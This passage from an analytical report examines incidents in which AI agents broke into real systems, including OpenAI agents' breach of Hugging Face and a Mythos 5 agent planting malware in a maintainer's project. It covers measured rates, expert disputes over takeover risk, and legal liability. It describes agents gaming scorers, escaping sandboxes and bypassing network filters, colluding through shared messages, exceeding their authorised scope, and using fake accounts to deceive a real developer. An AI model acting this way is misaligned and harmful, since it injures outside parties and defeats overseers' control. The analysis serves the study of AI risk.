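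OpenAI says it did not seek this behaviour and has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also says it did not mean to create the impossible training tasks in May, which depended on files the agents could not reach. Forlini's account of an earlier OpenAI talk could suggest that researchers set impossible tasks on purpose. OpenAI's explanation is believable, because training involves so many tasks that some will break, and because rewarding cheating normally hurts the developer. A model that copies a library learns little about how to write one, and its high score misleads the people training it.

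The boundary is less clear for milder shortcuts. OpenAI acknowledges that developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise. A company that rewards resourcefulness may therefore encourage some trespassing without wanting it. The company also has a reason to tolerate doubtful cases, because a resourceful agent is easier to sell than one that keeps stopping to ask.

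Neither OpenAI's technical report nor the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues contains evidence that OpenAI wanted its agents to enter other companies' systems, and neither Khlaaf nor Breunig claims that it did. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct route to the internet and closed one of their indirect routes days before the attack. The agents that wrote about permission treated the attack as outside their task, which would be surprising if OpenAI had trained them to regard it as the goal. However, OpenAI has not published its internal discussions of the training, and it removed some details about the research model's training from the outside inquiry. The lack of evidence is therefore less conclusive than it would be after a full investigation.

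Among the developers' published work, Hacker-Opus comes closest to deliberate design. Anthropic knowingly trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating, to find out what would follow. But its attacks took place in simulations, and Anthropic's purpose was to understand the danger, which is different from intending real break-ins.

On the available evidence, OpenAI did not deliberately design its agents to breach Hugging Face. It did design them to be persistent and to work together, and it chose which safeguards to leave off. It also rewarded some of the conduct that led to the breach, apparently by mistake. How serious that mistake was depends on what its staff knew. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, while the research model was still being developed. OpenAI also says it was already monitoring the reasoning in many of its most advanced training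 runs. If staff saw agents earn rewards for breaking out and left the tasks in place because scores were improving, they knowingly accepted a risk. But OpenAI's account suggests that it recognised the pattern only afterwards, using monitors it had improved with hindsight.

OpenAI now plans to use graders that check how an agent completed its task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. In the example of the 64 attempts, suppose the agent reported the task as impossible in eight of them, and the grader gave each of those a reward of 1. If the grader still missed the break-in, the break-in would receive one-ninth of the reinforcement instead of all of it. If the grader caught it, training would reinforce only the honest reports. OpenAI also intends to set clear thresholds for intervening when misconduct appears during training. If it kept the old rewards, it would find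 it much harder to call another such breach unforeseen, because it has seen what they can lead to.

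## Were the breaches rare accidents or signs of a general tendency?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided by chance. If that is right, a similar breach should be very unlikely when any of these conditions is missing. If models instead tend to exceed their authority whenever a task is hard and a way out is available, other tests should have produced similar behaviour, and the July breach stands out mainly for its scale.

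### How unusual the conditions were

The three uncommon conditions were not independent, since an agent stuck on an impossible task had more time to find the other agents' messages. They would therefore probably coincide more often than independent conditions would. If each condition held independently in one run out of a hundred, all three would hold in one run out of a million.

The conditions behind the breaches weren't rare at OpenAI either. In ExploitGym, 22 per cent of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. The company also concedes that faults in its infrastructure make it hard to ensure that every training task can be solved in the intended way.

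OpenAI's chronology shows related behaviour over the 11 weeks before the July escape. Agents first wrote a file of their own to the package server on 20 April. On 4 June they used the server to contact an outside relay service, and by 17 June they were exchanging messages through a second package server. These episodes all came from one company's systems, so they are not independent evidence of a general tendency. But they make it hard to accept that the agents' conduct in July was unexpected, though its scale may have been.

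### What the production-settings test can show

OpenAI's best evidence for calling the breach an outlier is that break-ins fell under its products' harness and instructions, in the best case by more than 100-fold. The company does not report the number of runs or the rate of break-ins before the drop.

The starting rate matters because a large relative drop can still leave a troubling number of cases. About 700 of at least 20,000 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, or at most 3.5 per cent. A 100-fold reduction would still leave about seven. Seven would probably have done much less damage than 700, but a single agent found the 14 access tokens and built the first malicious dataset.

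The number of runs matters because it takes many runs to establish that a rate is low. If a test produces no break-ins in *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show that the rate was no higher than 0.035 per cent, OpenAI would need

3 ÷ 0.00035 ≈ 8,600

runs without a single break-in.

It is also unclear which models OpenAI tested. It had stopped using the research model by 25 July, so the results may describe others.

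OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer over records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the records can't show how an agent would have reacted to being blocked. On 9 July an agent found a way around a network block, and an agent facing the reviewer might find a way around that too.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in these results, but a 100-fold effect is too large to dismiss for that reason. The test is decent evidence that the models' conduct depends heavily on their harness and instructions. It doesn't measure how often they would break in under conditions OpenAI did not try, and its baseline is evidence that they break in readily when their instructions are minimal.

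### The British tests with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across similar behaviour in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, by seven models, of a hacking challenge on two simulated company networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. The share of runs affected was

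10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8.2 per cent.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) rightly cautions that "17 against 2 is a count, not a rate", since one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions. Comparing the share of runs is more informative. Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models in none of their 44. However, AISI has not shown that the models worked under the same conditions.

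The runs also influenced each other. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), one Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub credentials so that other agents taking the test could use them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left exposed. The 8.2 per cent therefore does not come from 122 independent trials, because one agent's misconduct made another's easier, as it had on OpenAI's message board.

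These runs are a useful check on the misconfiguration account because AISI gave the agents internet access on purpose, whereas in Anthropic's tests a connection had been left open by mistake. The agents did not break out of a sandbox or try to. Their instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what the agents could and could not do on the internet.

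Some instructions were also misconfigured. They barred agents from the network needed for the intended solution, which made the task look impossible. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. AISI thinks this fault contributed but "does not fully explain" what happened, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs with sound instructions.

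### The pressure on a real maintainer

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and searched the internet for anything related to the challenge. It found a public code repository whose name matched a keyword from the fictional scenario. The agent guessed that a machine in the exercise would install updates from this project, and that it could therefore take control of the machine by adding malicious code to the project. The guess was wrong, and the project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

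The agent spent about 34 hours on this plan. It opened a pull request that combined hidden malware with a genuine bug fix, and wrote to the maintainer and another developer under invented identities. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, as the outsider who exposed the attack. When he warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, altered the code and used a second account to vouch for itself. Demir did not know he was arguing with a machine and began to doubt his conclusion, but he then ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the pull request.

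AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. It had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and discovered the campaign only when its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July.

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the run. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed it from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The 83 per cent rate applies only to runs that have already reached that point. If one run in 43 got that far, the attack would begin in about 2 per cent of all runs.

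AISI (2026) investigated whether Mythos 5's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended and respects its limits, had contributed to the incident. AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far, then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test. The edit did not lower the rate of attack, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out. A factual mistake about the target therefore can't explain its behaviour, which looks like a stable tendency of this model in this situation.

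Other models share a milder form of the tendency. A few days before the incident, AISI published results on how often models cheat in its hacking tests by taking out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried it at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, in 7.8 per cent. Most of this cheating presumably harmed nobody outside the test. But these figures are better evidence of a general tendency than the July campaign is, because AISI set out to measure the behaviour and found it in every model.

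### Two tests of Astra with opposite results

In both October analyses, newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the replayed situation. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

OpenAI makes a similar claim for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol in September. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes it as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope", and cites a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to seek excessive access or get around controls in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48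 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent.

An AISI test produced the opposite ranking. AISI ran a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and all outside targets simulated. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

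Part of the reversal may come from what each test counted. OpenAI counted how often a model went out of bounds, whereas AISI's figures count completed attacks, which also require skill. Suppose Sol attempted the attack in 40 per cent of runs and succeeded in 16 per cent of its attempts, while Astra attempted it in only 32 per cent but succeeded in 91 per cent. The completion rates would be

Sol: 0.40 × 0.16 ≈ 6.4 per cent

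Astra: 0.32 × 0.91 ≈ 29.1 per cent

In this invented example, Astra is less willing to break the rules but completes more than four times as many attacks, and the completion rate matters more to a potential victim.

But skill can't explain the whole discrepancy, because a model that never left its authorised scope would complete no such attacks, however skilled it was. Astra's 0 per cent therefore holds only for conditions similar to those in which OpenAI measured it. The 54,000 Codex tasks can't extend that result to AISI's conditions unless they included situations like the one AISI built. AISI's result is also limited, because everything in its test was simulated, and Astra may have noticed this and acted more freely than it would against real people.

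### METR's collection and OpenAI's later cases

In May 2026, before the July breach, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The incidents included agents escaping from sandboxes, giving themselves greater privileges, inventing results and trying to cover up misconduct. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information for the report.

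The 44 incidents show that agents from more than one developer had been getting around technical limits before July, which counts against treating OpenAI's breach as a rare accident. But not all of them are comparable to the Hugging Face breach, since inventing a result is very different from breaking in. Their number also depends on what four companies had noticed and were willing to share.

OpenAI has since reported further cases. One happened at Irregular, the contractor whose tests had put models from Anthropic, Meta and Google online by mistake. An OpenAI model looking for a fictional target broke into a real website with the same domain name and used credentials it found there. OpenAI stresses that this was separate from the Hugging Face incident, so Engadget was right to include the company among those affected by Irregular's error. The break-in closely resembles Claude Opus 4.7's,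 but both models faced almost the same setup, so the second case is weaker evidence of a general tendency than an unrelated one would be.

An OpenAI model also went against its instructions by posting to public GitHub, although this was not a break-in.

The September case is harder to blame on a faulty hacking benchmark, because OpenAI had disabled ExploitGym in July. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The agent did much less than those in July, but it got past the filter after OpenAI had just spent two months strengthening such restrictions.

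A few days later OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This counts against the idea that the models were steadily improving, since Astra's predecessor had scored 0 per cent on OpenAI's own test. Either the problem had returned or OpenAI had measured it better. The decision also suggests that OpenAI's tests can find the problem before release.

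### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

METR's 44 incidents can't be converted into a rate because there is no count of the occasions on which an incident could have happened. The rate would be one in a thousand tasks if the agents had completed 44,000, but one in a million if they had completed 44 million.

How rare the breaches appear depends on the denominator. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) gives Anthropic's first count as three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity runs, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and confirmed four incidents, or about one in 120 million. The rate fell because the later search included a vast number of transcripts in which a break-in was hardly possible, not because the model's conduct had become thousands of times safer.

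| Measurement | What counts as a case | Cases as a share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scope test, GPT-5.6 Sol | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |
| AISI's September simulation, GPT-6 Astra | A completed attack on simulated outside suppliers | 29.2% |
| AISI's cheating study, GPT-5.6 Sol | An attempt to use out-of-scope or prohibited means | 12.6% |
| AISI's July runs, seven models | At least one unsanctioned action on the live internet, successful or not | 8.2% |
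| Anthropic's July review | Unauthorised access to a real organisation | About 0.002% |
| METR's collection | An agent deliberately acting against its user's intentions | Unknown; 44 cases |

These figures were measured too differently to be averaged or used to rank developers. AISI's 8.2 per cent is almost 4,000 times Anthropic's 0.002 per cent, but AISI included failed attempts and gave every agent a hard hacking task with internet access. If AISI had counted only confirmed break-ins at real organisations, as Anthropic did, its figure would have been zero.

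The counts also depend on what developers look for and choose to publish. The disclosure dates, which cluster between July and September, reflect when companies looked or journalists asked, not when the breaches happened. Companies can also choose which results to emphasise. Socket points out that OpenAI described the unfavourable outside tests in Astra's system card but left them out of the launch announcement.

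These choices probably make the public list of incidents too short. But the published percentages probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because most come from hacking tests run with some safeguards turned off.

A low rate also doesn't make a breach unlikely overall. Suppose a developer ran 100,000 more tests like those in Anthropic's first review, each with an independent one-in-47,000 chance of an incident. The chance of at least one would be

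1 − (1 − 1/47,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

Breaches can thus be rare in any one run and still be something a developer should expect.

### The dispute over what the breaches mean

Some experts see little new in the agents' behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute compares it with the shortcuts that machine-learning systems have long found. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Willison was surprised that AISI had put no limits on its agents' network access. Given the unrestricted access and the missing classifiers, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

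This view is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of an unexpected outlier. Mitchell and Willison are right that if we should expect a capable agent with a hacking task and a way out of the test environment to attack outsiders, such attacks are a general tendency, and the people who set up the tests should have planned for them. But AISI had asked its agents to attack a simulated network, not to invent a reviewer and mislead a real maintainer, and its staff did not anticipate how far the agents would go.

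Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping the incidents together, because the models got online in different ways. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring them. Better monitoring would have shortened the attacks, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the models began them.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, argues that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix, not a quirk of one company's training, especially as the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it. The Indian Express reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has also disclosed such behaviour. Hobbhahn's argument is strong, though the developers train their models in similar ways and several used the same contractor, so their cases are not fully independent.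 He also thinks the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

The disclosures could also be read as advertising how powerful the models are, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. AISI's findings make this less plausible, because a government institute has no model to sell. OpenAI's actions also suggest real concern. The blogger thezvi quotes an August statement in which the company wrote that signals from its upcoming models called for "a broader approach" to safety than its existing framework. OpenAI would have had less reason to write that, or to shelve a finished model a month later, if it believed it had suffered a one-off accident.

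Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face transcripts, gave the most alarming interpretation. Writing in a personal capacity in late August, she compared the attack with the typical known cases of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. Compared with those cases, she felt that the July incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that agents inside an AI company could set up copies of themselves outside the company's control and disable the systems meant to detect them. They would then draw in newer models as the company handed over more of its work. She expected agents to be capable of the first step, though not necessarily a takeover, within about six months.

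The transcripts support part of this argument, because they show large-scale cooperation and an interest in altering records. But there is no agreed way to measure "halfway", and the later steps require things the July agents did not show, above all a goal that outlasts the test. The agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to evade human investigators, so the next group might leave much less evidence if it does try. The July breach can't settle whether future agents will try, but OpenAI took a week to recognise an attack that the agents barely tried to conceal from its staff.

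## Who is answerable when no person ordered the break-in?

When an agent breaks into a stranger's system without orders, somebody has to bear the loss, and prosecutors have to decide whether anyone committed a crime. Which laws can apply depends partly on why the break-in happened. The main hacking offences require that a person intended the access, so they fit cases of misuse and deliberate design. Negligence requires only that a person or company was careless, so it can also cover a faulty setup or an agent that chose the break-in itself.

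Several lawsuits that rely on OpenAI's break-ins were under way by mid-November 2026. No court had ruled on California's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No criminal charge, settlement or official finding of liability over the break-ins was publicly known.

### What the hacking offences require

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. The Act originally said "knowingly", but Congress changed the word in 1986 to avoid punishing people who accidentally access somebody else's files. Other offences in the Act cover damage that an intruder causes recklessly, or even without fault, but the intruder must still have entered intentionally.

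Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform a function intending to secure access to a program or data, the access they intend is unauthorised, and they know this at the time.

Neither offence requires malice, so a person who knowingly enters a company's servers without permission, out of curiosity and meaning no harm, still commits an offence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the Hugging Face breach as harm without malicious intent and points out that nobody told the model to attack the company. Of these two points, only the lack of an instruction helps OpenAI under these statutes.

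The British offence requires the intended access to be unauthorised, and here it was not. OpenAI's staff set computers running and intended the agents to gain access to programs, but those programs were the ExploitGym targets, which OpenAI was entitled to attack. The agents had no authority to enter Hugging Face, but there is no evidence that any of the staff intended them to do so.

A prosecutor might try to rely on the agents' plans instead, since some agents wrote that they lacked permission but carried on anyway. If a human employee had done this, the employer might also have been guilty under American law, which can hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. But that rule transfers a person's guilt, and an AI agent isn't a person in law, so a court would have to extend the rule to software. The court would also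 have to explain how OpenAI benefited from an attack whose main purpose was to fool OpenAI's own scorer.

Attacks that a person directed are easier to prosecute. American law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves, so using an agent gives people such as the operators of GTG-1002 no defence.

The large number of agents in a test makes intent harder to rule out. English courts can infer intention when a result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Suppose a developer launches 20,000 agents and has measured a one-in-4,000 chance that any one of them will break into an outside system. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is

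1 − (1 − 1/4,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

The developer would then know that a break-in was almost certain, though not which agent would carry it out or where. The courts developed this rule mainly in murder cases, and it is uncertain how they would apply it here. A prosecutor would also need evidence that somebody knew the rate before the test, and no public document shows that anyone at OpenAI did.

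### Negligence and the cost of precautions

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue for damages, but it excludes claims for negligent design of software. A company that an agent has broken into would therefore probably sue under ordinary negligence law. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates.

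The kind of loss Hugging Face suffered may be an obstacle to a negligence claim against OpenAI. In a 2019 gas leak case, California's Supreme Court ruled that nearby businesses could not recover lost income in negligence when the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which looks more like property damage than lost income does, but OpenAI could argue that these costs were purely financial.

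American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that isolating a test properly would cost $100,000 and a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million. If a careful developer would put the chance of a break-in at one in 1,000, the comparison is

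$10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = $10,000.

The precaution costs ten times as much as the expected loss, so leaving it out is not careless by this standard. But if agents have already escaped from a similar test, a careful developer might put the chance at one in 20:

$10,000,000 × 1/20 = $500,000.

The same precaution now costs a fifth of the expected loss. These figures are invented. A jury would have to decide what a careful developer would have estimated, which may differ from what the defendant believed.

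A first breach can still be negligent. A company that sets agents to attack software should consider what happens if they attack the wrong software. The company could argue that it had no reason to expect them to go so far, but once one developer discloses a breach, that argument is weaker for all the others. OpenAI had announced its own breach days before AISI's agents went after a real maintainer's project in late July.

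### Products that were never on the market

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the United States it normally applies to products that a company sells or otherwise supplies commercially. OpenAI's research model was a prototype that it never intended for the public. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. If that were true, a product claim would be much easier to bring.

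The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers defective software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, too late for the July breach. It wouldn't have helped Hugging Face anyway, because only individuals can claim under it, and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market. For data, the directive covers only the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally, and the agents mostly copied a company's data.

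The directive could help a person whose private files a commercial agent has deleted, even if somebody else was using the agent. That person would rarely have the transcript, but the directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

### What California's law on autonomous AI changes

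California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

AB 316 therefore removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. This matters in the lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit appears to be the first over the Hugging Face breach, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging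 Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on AB 316 and a California hacking statute, which covers those who "knowingly and without permission" access a computer or cause such access.

LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). AB 316 helps with this argument, but LASST must still establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Responders knew about some misconduct in June, but OpenAI did not recognise its agents' part in the July attack until a week after it ended. LASST would have to persuade the court that knowing about the earlier misconduct was enough.

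LASST also has to show that it can sue, since the agents did not hack it. The hacking statute lets the owners of affected computers sue for damages, so LASST is instead suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's claim that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from an association of doctors that had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. LASST's argument is plausible, but OpenAI can reply that explaining such incidents is LASST's normal work. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

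Hugging Face would have had a simpler claim. In July its chief executive asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution records and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO he decided somebody had to sue after Hugging Face indicated it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy the company.

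### A first breach and a breach after warnings

| Legal route | First, unforeseen breach | Breach after internal warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking offences | Very weak: nobody intended the access | Still weak, unless somebody knew a break-in was virtually certain or knowingly let one continue |
| Negligence | Depends on what precautions a careful tester would have taken | Much stronger, because the developer had reason to act |
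| Punitive damages in California | Very unlikely | Possible if a senior manager consciously disregarded the danger |
| Strict product liability | Depends on the product, its defect and whether it was on the market | Much the same, because fault is not required |
| AB 316 | The developer can't blame the agent's autonomy but can argue that the breach was unforeseeable | The developer can't blame the agent's autonomy and will struggle to call the breach unforeseeable |

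Warnings matter most to negligence. OpenAI's July breach fits the second column better than the first, because its staff had learned of agents misusing the package server before they restarted the tests. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A plaintiff could use this to argue that the company knew about a useful precaution and failed to take it.

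The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. The reviewers found no sign that these attempts succeeded. OpenAI didn't detect the probing at the time, and Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching it could have prevented the July breach. His findings support a claim that OpenAI should have known of the danger, which is enough for negligence, but they don't show that it did know.

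Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, depend on what the defendant actually knew. In California a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, and if the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally involved in the wrongdoing. If the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, their ignorance would help OpenAI more against punitive damages than against a negligence claim.

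A plaintiff may not be able to use OpenAI's later improvements to prove negligence. California generally excludes repairs made after an accident for that purpose, because otherwise defendants would have a reason not to make them. The rule would not exclude the fixes OpenAI made in early July, before the attack, as evidence of what the company knew.

### The contractor and the user

Irregular, the contractor that mistakenly gave several developers' models internet access during tests, didn't intend the break-ins either, so the hacking offences are no easier to apply to it. In a negligence claim, it might share liability with the developer. Suppose an agent causes a company $1 million in repair costs, and a California court finds the contractor 30 per cent at fault and the developer 70 per cent. The company can recover the full $1 million from either, and whichever one pays can then seek the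 other's share. Contracts between Irregular and its clients may divide such costs differently, but they don't bind the company the agent broke into.

Irregular told the affected developers about its error in late July. If another client's model now went online through the same kind of open connection, Irregular and any client it had notified would find it very hard to call the breach unforeseen.

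A user whose agent goes beyond its instructions is in a similar position. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its billing program, and the agent logs in with a library maintainer's leaked token. If the staff asked only for the repair, they did not intend the break-in. But an employee who sees a request to use the token, understands whose token it is and approves the request probably meets all three parts of the British offence.

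AB 316 also prevents the user from blaming the agent's autonomy in a California civil case. Whether the user was careless would depend on what permissions they gave the agent and what they knew about it. A business might have trouble claiming surprise if the developer had already reported the model using a stranger's token, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. A court would probably expect less of a hobbyist, who is unlikely to read technical documents before installing a coding agent.

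### The states' cases against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign suggests recklessness, while missing one suggests negligence. The state may not have to choose between them, because its case also rests on OpenAI's public assurances. If OpenAI told customers that it tested models under constant oversight when it did not, the state can argue that those statements were misleading whatever the agents intended.

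The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK notes that these were cases OpenAI had reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the total would be

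80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

OpenAI spends more than that in a day on the computing it uses to review its records for misconduct. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could matter far more to the company than the penalties.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports the company's complaint that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". Problems at other developers might help OpenAI argue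 that it followed industry practice, but they would also make such breaches easier to foresee.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the breach, over the safety of ChatGPT. The state's claims include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). In the autumn it asked for a temporary injunction, citing the Hugging Face breach and other break-ins, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT's users.

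A wider lawsuit followed on 12 November. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that nonprofits sued five developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control. They want the court to prevent future harm, so their case doesn't depend on assigning blame for one break-in.

### Inquiries by officials

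In early August, 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach. They warned in their letter that the company "may have violated State and federal law", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). Consumer protection law is attractive to the states because they can bring such cases themselves and need not prove that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face.

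Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). His judgement has no legal force, but a Senate inquiry could reveal who knew about the warnings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

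### The Medicare portal

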